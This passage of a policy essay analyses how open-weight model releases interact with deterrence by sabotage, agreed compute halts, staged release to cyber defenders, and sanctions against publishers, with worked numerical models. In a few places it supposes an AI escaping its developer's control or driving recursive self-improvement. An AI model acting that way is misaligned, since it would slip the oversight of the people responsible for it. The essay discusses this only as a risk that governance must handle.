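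The rate is uncertain. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, at which the same fall would take a little over three years instead of two. Pilz and colleagues cite work on image recognition in which the computing needed halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues also tried another method, which gave estimates from twofold to 400-fold with a median of about tenfold, but they call that result quite unreliable. A slower rate gives a threatener more time, but the computing needed falls under all these estimates.

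Progress can also come in sudden jumps, which an average doesn't show. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A government that expected steady progress could lose about two years of its margin if one such idea were published.

The example starts close to the present frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some used far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anyone who judged the danger of these projects by outside estimates of their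 training runs would have thought the projects bigger than they were.

The figure is less alarming for two reasons. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the discussion site LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, who would need more computing to match the same model until they learned its methods. However, a follower does not have to repeat the experiments that showed the leader what to train, and the figure probably leaves those out.

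A threatener could respond by giving up on each capability once the public has it and trying to prevent the next. Deterrence would then delay each capability, giving defenders time to prepare. But while the leaders hold back, other developers can catch up. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. If threats kept the leaders from advancing, these followers would become the most advanced developers, and the threatener would have to restrain them too.

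### Starting from a public model

The table assumes that every project trains from scratch, but a developer who downloads a strong model can skip most of the computation. Suppose that a public model took 10^25 operations to train and that adding a dangerous skill takes another 10^23. On the table's assumptions, a developer starting from scratch would need about 2,900 chips for 100 days, while one starting from the public weights would need 29 chips for the same period.

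Sabotaging 29 chips would be easy, but finding them among all the world's chips might be nearly impossible. Both figures for the operations are invented, but small additions to an existing model can clearly matter. Z.ai, for example, attributed all of GLM-5.3's gains to post-training. Abecassis also warns that after a model's first tests, developers can extend its abilities in unforeseen ways through further training or software that lets it use tools. Testing a model before release may therefore not reveal what others will build from it.

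Hardware still limits this route. Kimi K3 barely fits into an eight-chip server when it is only answering questions, and training takes considerably more memory. The leading developers also still pay for long initial training runs, presumably because refinement alone would not take them as far. A public model is therefore a good starting point for adding a particular skill, but a less obvious way to overtake the leaders in general ability.

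A public model might also do some of the research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says AI systems are increasingly involved in building their successors, and proposes tracking how much of the research they do. A laboratory can report this about itself, but nobody can collect such figures from everyone who runs a public model on their own machines. McCandlish expects AI research into algorithms to speed up progress even if training runs grow little, so the costs in the table might fall faster still.

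*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a sabotage regime in which each state would have to detect and stop a rival within the rival's breakout time, the time it takes to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. AI that could automate AI research might make that time very short, even for a state with few chips. The paper suggests that states might have to delete such systems and return to weaker ones, and predicts that this would be difficult to verify. If the weights were public, even willing states could not go back.

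The usual reply is that research at scale still requires many chips. Delaney argues that China might remain uncompetitive even with the same models as the United States, because it is short of computing power. A group with 64 chips could use a public model to work on algorithms, but it would have little computing power left for experiments. A state with a hundred thousand chips could run the same model, or a better private one, and test far more of the model's proposals.

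This reply is convincing for an intelligence recursion meant to win a race. The winner has to outpace rivals with enormous resources, so any serious attempt should, for some time, remain large enough to find and disrupt. The reply is weaker when a developer only needs to reach a fixed level of capability. A small developer that wants a model able to attack power grids only has to match what someone else achieved earlier, and each improvement in efficiency reduces the number of chips it needs. Threats of sabotage are therefore likely to stop preventing the spread of particular dangerous capabilities before they stop deterring bids for dominance. If automated research made small experiments much more productive, the threats could eventually fail at both.

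### An agreed halt

The alternative is to stop everyone by agreement. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. People could keep using current AI.

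Under the assumptions used for the earlier table, a hidden cluster of 16 chips would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, long enough that somebody might well notice it. It would perform 10^22 operations in under three weeks. The limit therefore makes it hard to train a model secretly from scratch but does little to prevent small additions to existing models.

The protection from a chip limit would also erode if algorithms kept improving. If they became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year and to fewer than two after two years to keep the same protection. Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research towards more capable general AI. They consider such a ban enforceable partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Most researchers would find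 the ban remarkably intrusive, and Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. But it would address the falling cost of training, which sabotage hardly affects because published algorithms remain available after a data centre is destroyed.

A halt meant to keep dangerous capabilities out of public hands would also have to restrict publication. The training limits would prevent new public models above the line, but they would not by themselves stop a developer from releasing a powerful model finished before the halt, or a thief from leaking one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists restrictions on open-source AI among the measures states could adopt together, even under a regime of mutual sabotage. Inspectors and courts could enforce such a rule against a developer that planned a release, whereas a rival relying on threats would have to guess which developer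 to threaten and when.

Neither approach can do much about weights that are already public. By the estimates Scher and colleagues use, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took more than 10^24 operations to train, so anyone can download models that nobody would be allowed to train under the agreement. Models that were public when a halt began would remain available, and people could build on them with a few hidden chips.

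BackslashN reads Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing, because unmonitored clusters may already be big enough to matter. This is a serious problem for a limit near 10^26, which McCandlish says can miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 as a threshold for regulation since June 2026. The proposed ban at 10^24 is a hundred times lower than 10^26 and would still catch training runs as large as those behind most frontier models. But it leaves less room for error than it did in 2025, because better methods will make models trained at the limit more capable.

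Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would also sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up the American lead, risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They acknowledge that the political will for it did not exist when they wrote.

Developers have since begun to discuss a milder version. Kaplan was answering a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only when they were better able to understand and monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include outside evaluators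 inside the laboratories and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

These proposals could slow the frontier without threats to attack data centres, but they would do less about the capability floor. Limits that the leading American laboratories adopt do not bind an open-weight developer in another country, who would gain time to catch up. Pretraining loss also does not measure gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would miss much of the capability a developer can add to a downloaded model.

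Threats and agreements can be used together. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary states are unlikely to accept a halt without some way to detect and stop violations, and they see deterrence as a route to one. Scher and colleagues would begin enforcement with diplomacy and sanctions, but would also let members escalate to disrupting a project that broke the rules. Unlike states relying on deterrence alone, these members would already have located most of the chips and would have a shared rule to enforce. States might use the threat of sabotage to gain the few years they need to negotiate such an agreement, but any model published in the meantime will still be available when the halt begins.

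## The argument that open release reduces the need for deterrence

Open release weakens threats of sabotage, but it might also make them less necessary. One argument is that release narrows the gap between rival states, which fear each other's projects because they could be left far behind. This is somewhat persuasive where states mainly fear domination. Another argument is that withholding a model mostly delays people who would use it for protection, because the most dangerous actors soon get something similar elsewhere. This depends on how long withholding delays each group, which nobody has measured.

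### The gap between rivals

A reply to Wildeford and Delaney, printed below their essay, defends MAIM but concedes the premise of the first argument. It says that a rival's AI gravely endangers a state when the gap between the two sides' AI is large, whatever level the rival has reached. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, they would have less reason to attack each other's projects. The reply also says that stealing a rival's weights is arguably a form of sabotage, because theft narrows the gap.

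Publishing weights narrows the gap in AI capabilities for every country at once, without theft. This could matter most to countries that can't build a frontier model. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Access to a strong public model might make such a country less desperate.

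*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formula for a state that cares about its relative position:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

where ψ measures how much the state minds its rival's strength. Take ψ = 1, and suppose that one state has a model worth 100 and another has a model worth 60. The second state's security is −40. If it can download a public model worth 90, its security rises to −10. Sabotage that reduced the leader's model from 100 to 70 would have had the same effect, so for a state like this a release can do some of the work of an attack.

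The formula leaves out dangers that both states share, such as an AI that escapes its developer's control. It also takes the public model's quality as given, although that quality depends on which developers choose to publish their models.

### Which developers publish

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models publication as a move in a research race. A developer that publishes gets bug fixes, improvements and a reputation that attracts recruits, but its competitors can build on what it has published. In the model, the winner takes all, so each developer cares only about how far ahead of or behind its best rival it is. It publishes when its own gain is at least as large as the resulting rise in its best rival's position.

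The table illustrates this with invented figures. Publishing adds 8 points to the publisher's position, and how much it helps the others depends on how good the published model is.

| | Nobody publishes | Second developer publishes | Leader publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 | 103 | 108 |
| Second developer | 70 | 78 | 90 |
| Third developer | 60 | 72 | 80 |
| Leader's lead over the second | 30 | 25 | 18 |

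The second developer publishes because it gains 8 points while the leader gains only 3. The leader keeps its model private because publishing would shrink its lead by 12 points. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that developers far behind have the most reason to publish. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic analysis of companies' decisions, also finds that a larger quality lead favours keeping a model closed. Both results fit the current market, where the best models are closed and the best open ones trail them by months.

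Releases by followers therefore narrow the gap to the leader without closing it. In the example, the second developer's release cuts the third developer's gap to the leader from 40 points to 31. That may reassure a government that fears falling hopelessly behind, but it is less reassuring to one that fears what the leader will build next.

The race model can't show whether publication makes the world safer, because Mladenovic and colleagues measure social welfare by total scientific progress. A release that brought everyone closer to a dangerous capability would count as a gain.

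### How a small gap can grow

The reply to Wildeford and Delaney also identifies the main weakness of the first argument. If AI development speeds up, perhaps during an intelligence recursion, a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability.

If one state is three months ahead of another, its lead amounts to 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index at the frontier's recent pace of about 14 points a year. In a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that pace, the same three months would amount to 35 points, or two and a half years of progress at the current rate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that such a self-reinforcing lead could give other states a strong incentive to pre-empt it.

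For openness to prevent this by letting everyone start the recursion together, the leader would have to publish its best model just before its lead became most valuable, when it would have the most to lose. Even then, states with the same model would have different numbers of chips.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected that developers would differ mainly in computing power and data once they all had the same algorithms. He used "openness" to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. This goes further than releasing weights, which gives others a finished model but not necessarily the method for building the next one.

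Bostrom suggested that openness could make one company less likely to pull ahead suddenly, because computing power, rather than a closed laboratory's secret discovery, would decide the contest. Computing power is already spread across many countries, and governments can control it to some extent. But if only one idea were missing and plenty of hardware were already available, openness would give a small group a better chance of finding that idea first.

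### A closer race

Bostrom's main concern was that openness would bring more developers close to the frontier, making it harder for the leader to be careful. Suppose making an advanced AI safe takes six months of work after the AI is otherwise finished. A developer with a two-year lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead can do it only by giving up first place, possibly to somebody less careful. Bostrom applied the same reasoning to safety measures that reduce performance. A leader might accept an AI that ran a hundred times slower, at least for a while, if it had a large margin, but not in a close race.

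*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of two states to study when pausing would be in each state's own interest. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to maximise safety. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from the catastrophe on the same scale.

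The next table applies their formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing. "Far ahead" means the leader would have a 95 percent chance of winning if both states made the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | States level | One state far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 3 | Both pause if each trusts the other | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both pause if each trusts the other | Both pause |

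Closing the gap between the leader and the follower can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on how bad both governments think a catastrophe would be compared with how good a safe win would be. If they think a catastrophe would be only as bad as a safe win would be good, closing the gap makes a cautious leader start racing too. If they think it would be three times as bad, closing the gap helps, provided that they trust each other, because the follower no longer has to gamble to catch up. If they think it would be five times as bad, closing the gap replaces a dependable pause with one that requires trust.

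The model shows more clearly that a smaller advantage for the winner would make a pause easier to agree on. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of winning, evenly matched states could agree to pause once C reached about 0.8, instead of about 1.6. Roussel and colleagues include benefits that spill over to the loser in this part of the model, and a credible promise to share the winning technology would increase those benefits. Bostrom also thought that rivals who expected to share in the gains would have less reason to put speed before safety.

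The promise is hard to make credible. A developer that publishes its models today can stop when one becomes valuable enough, and Bostrom pointed out that a reversible policy of openness doesn't commit anyone to sharing later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a related promise, in which the United States would commit not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. According to the paper, this would be hard to achieve if adversaries are very confident that America would gain such an advantage and abuse it, but more promising if they are unsure. A leader in AI could make such a promise without publishing any weights.

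Openness may affect companies differently from governments. The essay *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?* uses a simple revenue model in which a company can charge customers only for how much better its closed model is than the best open one. If customers value the closed model at $10 a day and the open one at $6, the company can charge $4. An open model worth $8 would cut that to $2. Improving the closed model from $10 to $12 would still bring in another $2 a day. But if the company expected an open model worth $11 to appear soon, the upgrade would earn only $1 a day after that release, and the company might decide not to upgrade.

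The essay assumes a single closed developer and ignores how open models help people train closed ones. Its conclusion that open models reduce the incentive to race, or leave it unchanged, is plausible for companies that depend on subscription revenue, but a government that wants military superiority doesn't need customers. Such a government might even join a race it had considered lost if public weights brought its researchers close to the leaders.

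### Dangers between equals

Even if open release gave two states equal AI capabilities, each would still be at risk from the other's mistakes. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion would justifiably alarm a state's allies as well as its rivals, because an AI that escaped control would threaten them all. An ally has little reason to fear domination, so its alarm would have little to do with the gap in capabilities between the two states.

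One argument for openness is that many AIs of similar strength might keep one another in check. Bostrom thought this argument weak. Having several AIs does not guarantee that any will act in people's interests, and they might interact in unexpected ways. Openness would also encourage developers to build on the same code, so their AIs might all have the same flaw.

Equal access to capable models also does not protect against misuse by small groups. Bostrom imagined a future in which anyone could cheaply engineer a destructive microorganism, while protection remained prohibitively expensive. With many independent actors, somebody would eventually release one, by accident or on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues treat keeping such capabilities from rogue actors as a separate task from deterrence between states. An open release that eases tension between two great powers can make that task harder.

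Commey compares this with the spread of cheap drones in Ukraine. Drones gave the smaller army reconnaissance and precision strikes that had once required far more money, which helped it against a larger, better-equipped opponent. Then both armies adopted them, the early advantage shrank, and cheap attacks forced both sides to buy expensive defences. The gap between the armies narrowed, but their total destructive capability grew.

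Open release can therefore reduce the fear of domination, which is one reason to threaten a rival's project, without reducing the fear of accidents and misuse. A state that fears accidents or misuse still needs some way to restrain dangerous projects, but it would have less leverage because the owner of a sabotaged project could fall back on the public model.

### Whom withholding delays

The second argument depends on whether adversaries or defenders find substitutes faster. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries find them at a rate of 0.95 a year (λS) and defenders at 0.70 (λD), so adversaries wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43.

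To compare the groups over the long run, Commey adds up the time that each has the capability, giving earlier years more weight. The total is

discounted access = λ / [ρ × (λ + ρ)],

where ρ is the discount rate, 0.35 a year in the baseline. A group that had the capability from the first day would score 1/ρ, or about 2.86.

| | Model withheld | Model released at once | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
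| Sophisticated adversaries | 2.09 | 2.86 | 0.77 |
| Defenders | 1.90 | 2.86 | 0.95 |

Discounted access always rises with λ, so withholding the model leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. In that case, releasing the model removes the imbalance, and defenders gain more from the release than adversaries do.

The argument fails if defenders find substitutes for the model faster than adversaries do. In one of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2. After a year, immediate release has added about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders. The argument can also fail when adversaries are faster, if access is worth much more to them. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, and each unit of access is worth five times as much to adversaries,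 release adds slightly more to adversaries than to defenders after a year.

The comparison of λS with λD also leaves out opportunistic attackers, the group that withholding a model's weights delays most. A government has to weigh how much release helps hospitals and software maintainers against how much it helps these attackers.

In a simplified version of the model, Commey calculates how quickly sophisticated adversaries must find substitutes before release becomes better than withholding. The threshold is

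λS* = ρ × θ / (1 − θ).

Here θ is the advantage of withholding when adversaries have no other route to the capability, divided by the harm they would do if they had it from the start. If θ were 0.7, the threshold would be about 0.82 a year, so release would be better if adversaries found a substitute in less than about 15 months on average. If θ were 1 or more, for example because opportunistic misuse was severe, withholding would be better however quickly sophisticated adversaries found a substitute. More productive defenders lower the threshold, provided that release reaches enough of them.

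The case for release is strongest when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, because withholding the weights then deprives defenders of a tool without denying that state anything. Commey concludes that release is better if its yearly benefits, minus the harm from extra misuse, exceed ρ times the one-time loss from making the weights irretrievable. With ρ at 0.35, a loss of 10 would require a net benefit of more than 3.5 a year.

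Commey takes λS as given, but deterrence could change it. A state can get a substitute by building its own model, and a credible threat of sabotage might slow that down. If threats reduced λS from 0.95 to 0.5, the adversaries' discounted access would fall to about 1.68, below the defenders' 1.90, and withholding would favour the defenders. The argument that withholding delays the wrong people therefore holds only if threats do little to slow adversaries down. This may be true, since adversaries can also steal weights or train on a closed model's outputs, and sabotaging a project would prevent neither. But an argument that holds only where deterrence has already failed can't show that deterrence is unnecessary.

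### A head start for defenders

A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first and publish the weights later. This helps only if the defenders finish protecting themselves before the weights appear and before adversaries find a substitute. In Commey's example of slow defenders and fast adversaries, even a one-year head start gives only an 11 percent chance of success, and a longer one would barely raise it. To improve those odds, a developer would have to help defenders install protection faster or make its weights harder to steal.

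*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the contest over software flaws in more detail. Defenders have to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users take about nine weeks to install. Attackers only have to find the flaw and build a working exploit, or work backwards from a published fix. In each weekly round, each side's chance of completing its next step depends on the AI model it uses.

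Their estimates of those chances imply the average times below for one flaw. The attackers' times assume that they find the flaw themselves.

| | Attackers have an exploit | Defenders ship a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both use Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only defenders use Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up attackers more than defenders, while giving it only to defenders lets them ship first on average. Landolt and colleagues found that when both sides moved from OpenAI's older GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became more frequent and defenders ended up only slightly better off. As in the contest between states, the gap between the two sides' models matters more than how capable the models are. But here a gap that favors defenders is protective, so the aim is to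 preserve it for a while.

They calculated that the best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks with two flaws at stake and 12 weeks with one. They cite Mozilla's use of the model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before its public release, about ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Opus 4.6.

The exact lengths are not very reliable. Landolt and colleagues had five simulated experts, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimate the weekly chances from test results. They also chose a penalty for delay from the range in which a limited head start is the best option. They assume attackers keep using the older model throughout the head start, whereas Commey allows them to find a substitute at any time. At Commey's baseline rates, defenders would have about a 58 percent chance of finishing within 168 days and before sophisticated adversaries had a substitute. Open-weight models trail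 closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, which is about as long as that period, so another developer's release could end the head start early.

Choosing which defenders get early access is a political decision as well as a technical one. A fix to Firefox protects its users in every country, including rivals. But a group of mostly American companies with early access to the best hacking model also has a better tool for attack than anyone in China, and Beijing might not believe they will use it only for defence. Giving defenders a head start could therefore widen the gap between states, which openness is supposed to narrow. Sharing the results widely, or including foreign maintainers of important software in the group, would reduce this problem without publishing the weights.

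### Four release policies compared

Commey compares four policies by their benefits minus the harm they allow. A developer can control access, give defenders a head start before publishing, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish immediately with minimal restrictions. In the baseline case, a head start of 1.72 years scores best at −1.067, just ahead of immediate release with safeguards at −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459, and minimally restricted release scores −1.955. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the model limits the head start to two years.

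The baseline values are only illustrations, so Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, with each input's values spread over a chosen range. The table shows how often each policy came out best, first with these reference ranges and then with wider ones.

| Policy | Reference ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Head start for defenders, then release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
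| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

A policy that wins in 43.6 percent of the combinations does not have a 43.6 percent chance of being right, because nobody knows how likely each combination is. Widening the ranges alone brought controlled access almost level with safeguarded release. Some of the wins, especially those for the head start, are nearly ties.

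With the reference ranges, controlled access wins 2.5 percent of the time when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and 38.2 percent when it is in the highest. It wins 25.3 percent of the time when adversaries are slowest relative to defenders in finding substitutes, and 12.9 percent when they are fastest. The case for withholding therefore depends more on the harm done by opportunists than on the speed of sophisticated adversaries, although the argument about delay focuses on that speed.

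Commey lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured, including how long adversaries and defenders each take to get a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how much harm comes from attackers who could act only because of a public release. Researchers know roughly how far open models trail closed ones on tests, but they can't infer from that how long a particular intelligence service or hospital would have to wait for a substitute. A government could start by recording when defenders get access to each new model and when they finish installing the protection they build with it.

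## Whether a release can be deterred

A threat is most likely to prevent a release if it reaches a known developer, or that developer's government, before the weights are public. Afterwards, a government can only punish the publisher, which does not recover the weights. Punishment then makes sense only if it discourages later releases, and a developer may reasonably doubt that any government will accept the drawbacks of imposing sanctions for such an uncertain benefit.

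### Stopping a developer beforehand

Denial has to begin before a model is finished, because a finished model is easy to back up and quick to publish. At one gigabit a second, a developer could upload Kimi K3's weights in just over three hours. The training run is easier to stop, by disabling the project or withholding the chips it needs.

Neither measure is well suited to deterring publication. Months before a model is finished, its developer may not have decided whether to publish the weights. OpenAI, for example, publishes the weights of some models and keeps others private. A threat deters publication only if the penalty depends on it, so a developer that will be attacked either way gains nothing by promising to keep the weights private.

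A chip shortage might even encourage a release. Moonshot couldn't serve all its customers in July, and a developer in that position can release its model so that other companies can host it.

A demand not to publish is easy to obey, because the developer only has to keep the weights private and can still sell access through an API. It could also agree to wait six months, though a competitor may have released something better by then. Violations are easy to detect, since a developer that publishes weights wants people to find them, but a government sees the violation only after the weights are public. Advance notice is rare, though Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported on July 16 that Moonshot would release Kimi K3's weights on July 27.

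The United States threatened Chinese developers during those 11 days. On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on those that had stolen American companies' intellectual property, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). Moonshot still published on schedule, according to Caixin Global's *Moonshot Open Sources Kimi K3 as US China AI Tensions Intensify* (2026).

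This was not a clean test of deterrence, though it looks like a failure. Bessent objected to theft, which keeping the weights private would not have remedied, and he said that the administration supported open-source models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, similarly argues that Washington should sanction industrial-scale fraud and leave ordinary distillation alone. A threat aimed at theft or fraud gives a developer a reason to change its training methods, or to hide them better, but little reason to withhold a finished model.

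### Why threats of punishment are hard to believe

In a fait accompli, a state takes something without its opponent's consent and leaves the opponent to choose between accepting the loss and escalating. The political scientist Dan Altman's *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015) found that since 1918 states had gained territory this way far more often than by coercing an opponent into giving it up. States now tend to seize small areas and then try to avoid war, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*. The victim may decide that a small area isn't worth fighting for.

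A release puts an objecting government in a similar position. The model is already public before the government can respond, so the government can only weigh the consequences of responding. Altman also found that two-thirds of the land grabs targeted grey areas, such as islands between two countries or unclear stretches of border. Any threshold for dangerous models would create grey areas too. A developer could publish a model that scores just below the threshold, or one that lacks only the last stage of training, which others could add.

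A state that can deter larger acts may still be unable to deter a release. In slides posted by the research company NSI (2018), Altman argues that a state can credibly deter an outright attack and still fail to deter a fait accompli. Similarly, a government that would certainly go to war over an invasion might do nothing about an open-weight release.

A release is harder to deter than a land grab for two reasons. First, a state can give back land, and Altman recommends preparing to reverse faits accomplis as well as to deter them. Nobody can take back released weights because, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, other people can pass copies on without the developer knowing. Second, a land grab deprives the victim of the land, whereas a release gives the objecting government a copy of the model too, so one that mainly feared falling behind has less to be angry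 about.

Even a reversible fait accompli can be hard to undo. War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, gives Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956 as an example of a fait accompli that involved no gradual advance and no threat. Britain, France and Israel invaded a few months later but withdrew under American pressure, and Egypt kept the canal.

### What punishment can gain

Since punishment cannot undo a release, its value to the government that imposes it is roughly

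harm prevented = n × d × h × u,

where n is the number of later releases it might influence, d is how much it reduces the chance of each, h is the harm each would do, and u is the share of the withheld models that no other developer replaces. Only releases that would raise the capability floor again count towards n, because a second model with the same abilities adds little.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each later release would cause harm of 10, that sanctions now would make each one 20 percentage points less likely, and that sanctions would cost the government 6 in lost trade and retaliation.

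| | Harm prevented | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Five later releases, no replacements | 10 | 4 |
| Five later releases, half replaced | 5 | −1 |
| Two later releases, no replacements | 4 | −2 |

Sanctions are worthwhile only if competitors would not publish similar models anyway. A developer that expects them to do so can therefore doubt the threat of sanctions, even if the government means it. The threat may also be least believable for the most harmful release, because once the public has the capability a government feared most, punishment can prevent less further harm.

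Replacement also limits what a government gains by deterring one publisher completely. In Commey's model, the rate at which an adversary might get a substitute is the sum of the rates for each separate route. If one developer's releases contributed 0.25 a year to the baseline rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, deterring that developer would lengthen their average wait by only about four and a half months. Opportunists have few other routes, so they might have to wait much longer, but only if no other developer published an adequate model.

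Governments do not always weigh punishment this calmly. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicts that they will do little about open models until criminals use one to cause visible damage, and will then panic and ban them. This seems plausible. If it is right, threats to punish a release would be least credible before the first disaster, when they could do the most good.

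### Making punishment automatic

Altman's slides describe a clear declaration of policy as "no panacea" and tripwires as often preferable. The American garrison in West Berlin was a tripwire during the Cold War. It was too small to hold the city, but a Soviet attack would have killed American soldiers and made it very hard for the United States to stay out, even though retaliation would still have been dangerous.

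A tripwire for model releases could be a penalty that takes effect without a new decision. Legislators could write sanctions into law, or a chip supplier could sign contracts that end if the customer publishes a model above an agreed threshold. The chip firmware licences that Hendrycks and colleagues propose could do the same if renewal depended on keeping certain weights private. Altman warns that placing a tripwire can provoke an opponent, and a foreign government could well see a remote veto over its companies' chips as a provocation.

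Liability solves part of the credibility problem in another way. People harmed with the help of a published model would sue because they want compensation, so they don't need to expect any effect on later publishers. Commey writes a private developer's aim as

profit − χ × harm,

where χ is the share of the harm that the developer counts as its own cost. If publishing a model would add 5 to profit and 20 to harm, the developer would publish whenever χ was below 0.25. Liability raises χ. It would do so only modestly for a foreign company with no assets in the country where the victims live, or for a small one that a single large judgment would bankrupt. Victims would also have to show that the model contributed to their injury, which could be difficult if the attacker had altered it and several others would have done.

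### What nuclear sanctions achieved

The best evidence that threatened sanctions can prevent an act comes from nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that American sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to halt those already under way. The threat of sanctions became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote it into law and the United States began imposing sanctions regularly. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

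The policy's success is easy to overlook because states that sanctions would badly hurt tend not to start what would trigger them. The states that Washington does sanction are mostly those that had already decided to accept the harm, so someone who judged the policy only by those cases would think it useless. People could make a similar mistake about open weights, because a release that a developer quietly abandons leaves no public record.

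The effect of American sanctions policy depended largely on the target. Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, found that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after the policy began in the late 1970s. A credible threat could also stop an existing programme if the state was dependent and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up programmes they had started. Many dependent states also had American military protection, which reduced their need for a bomb, but they had it before the late 1970s too, so the timing supports Miller's view that sanctions mattered. Reviewers of Miller's later book were largely persuaded. In ISSF's *Roundtable 11-9*, Julia MacDonald called its emphasis on American sanctions convincing.

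If the same pattern held for AI, American threats would work best on developers that rely on American chips, cloud services, investors or customers, including many in allied countries. Chinese developers still want American chips, but Washington already restricts the best ones, so it has less left to withhold. Offering them more chips for keeping certain models private might influence them more, though the chips would also help them train and run those models.

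The comparison is weaker in other respects. A nuclear programme takes years, which gives the United States time to find it and negotiate, while a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon. A new nuclear state also doesn't give every other state the bomb, so sanctions that deter nine states out of ten achieve most of their purpose. If nine developers out of ten are deterred from releasing weights, the tenth can still supply everyone who would have used the others' models.

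Once a developer has released a model, it also has little to offer in exchange for sanctions relief. Miller (2019) recommends giving states prompt and meaningful relief when they agree to a nuclear deal. A state can freeze or dismantle its programme in return, but a developer that has already published its weights can only promise to withhold its next model. Miller also suggests putting nonproliferation ahead of other disputes, so that a state knows compliance will bring relief. Developers had no such assurance under the American threat of July 2026, because a developer could have withheld its weights and still faced sanctions over distillation.

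A government's other interests can also weaken its threat. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, then resumed it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan a valuable partner. A government might drop sanctions on an AI developer to secure a trade agreement.

### Working through the host government

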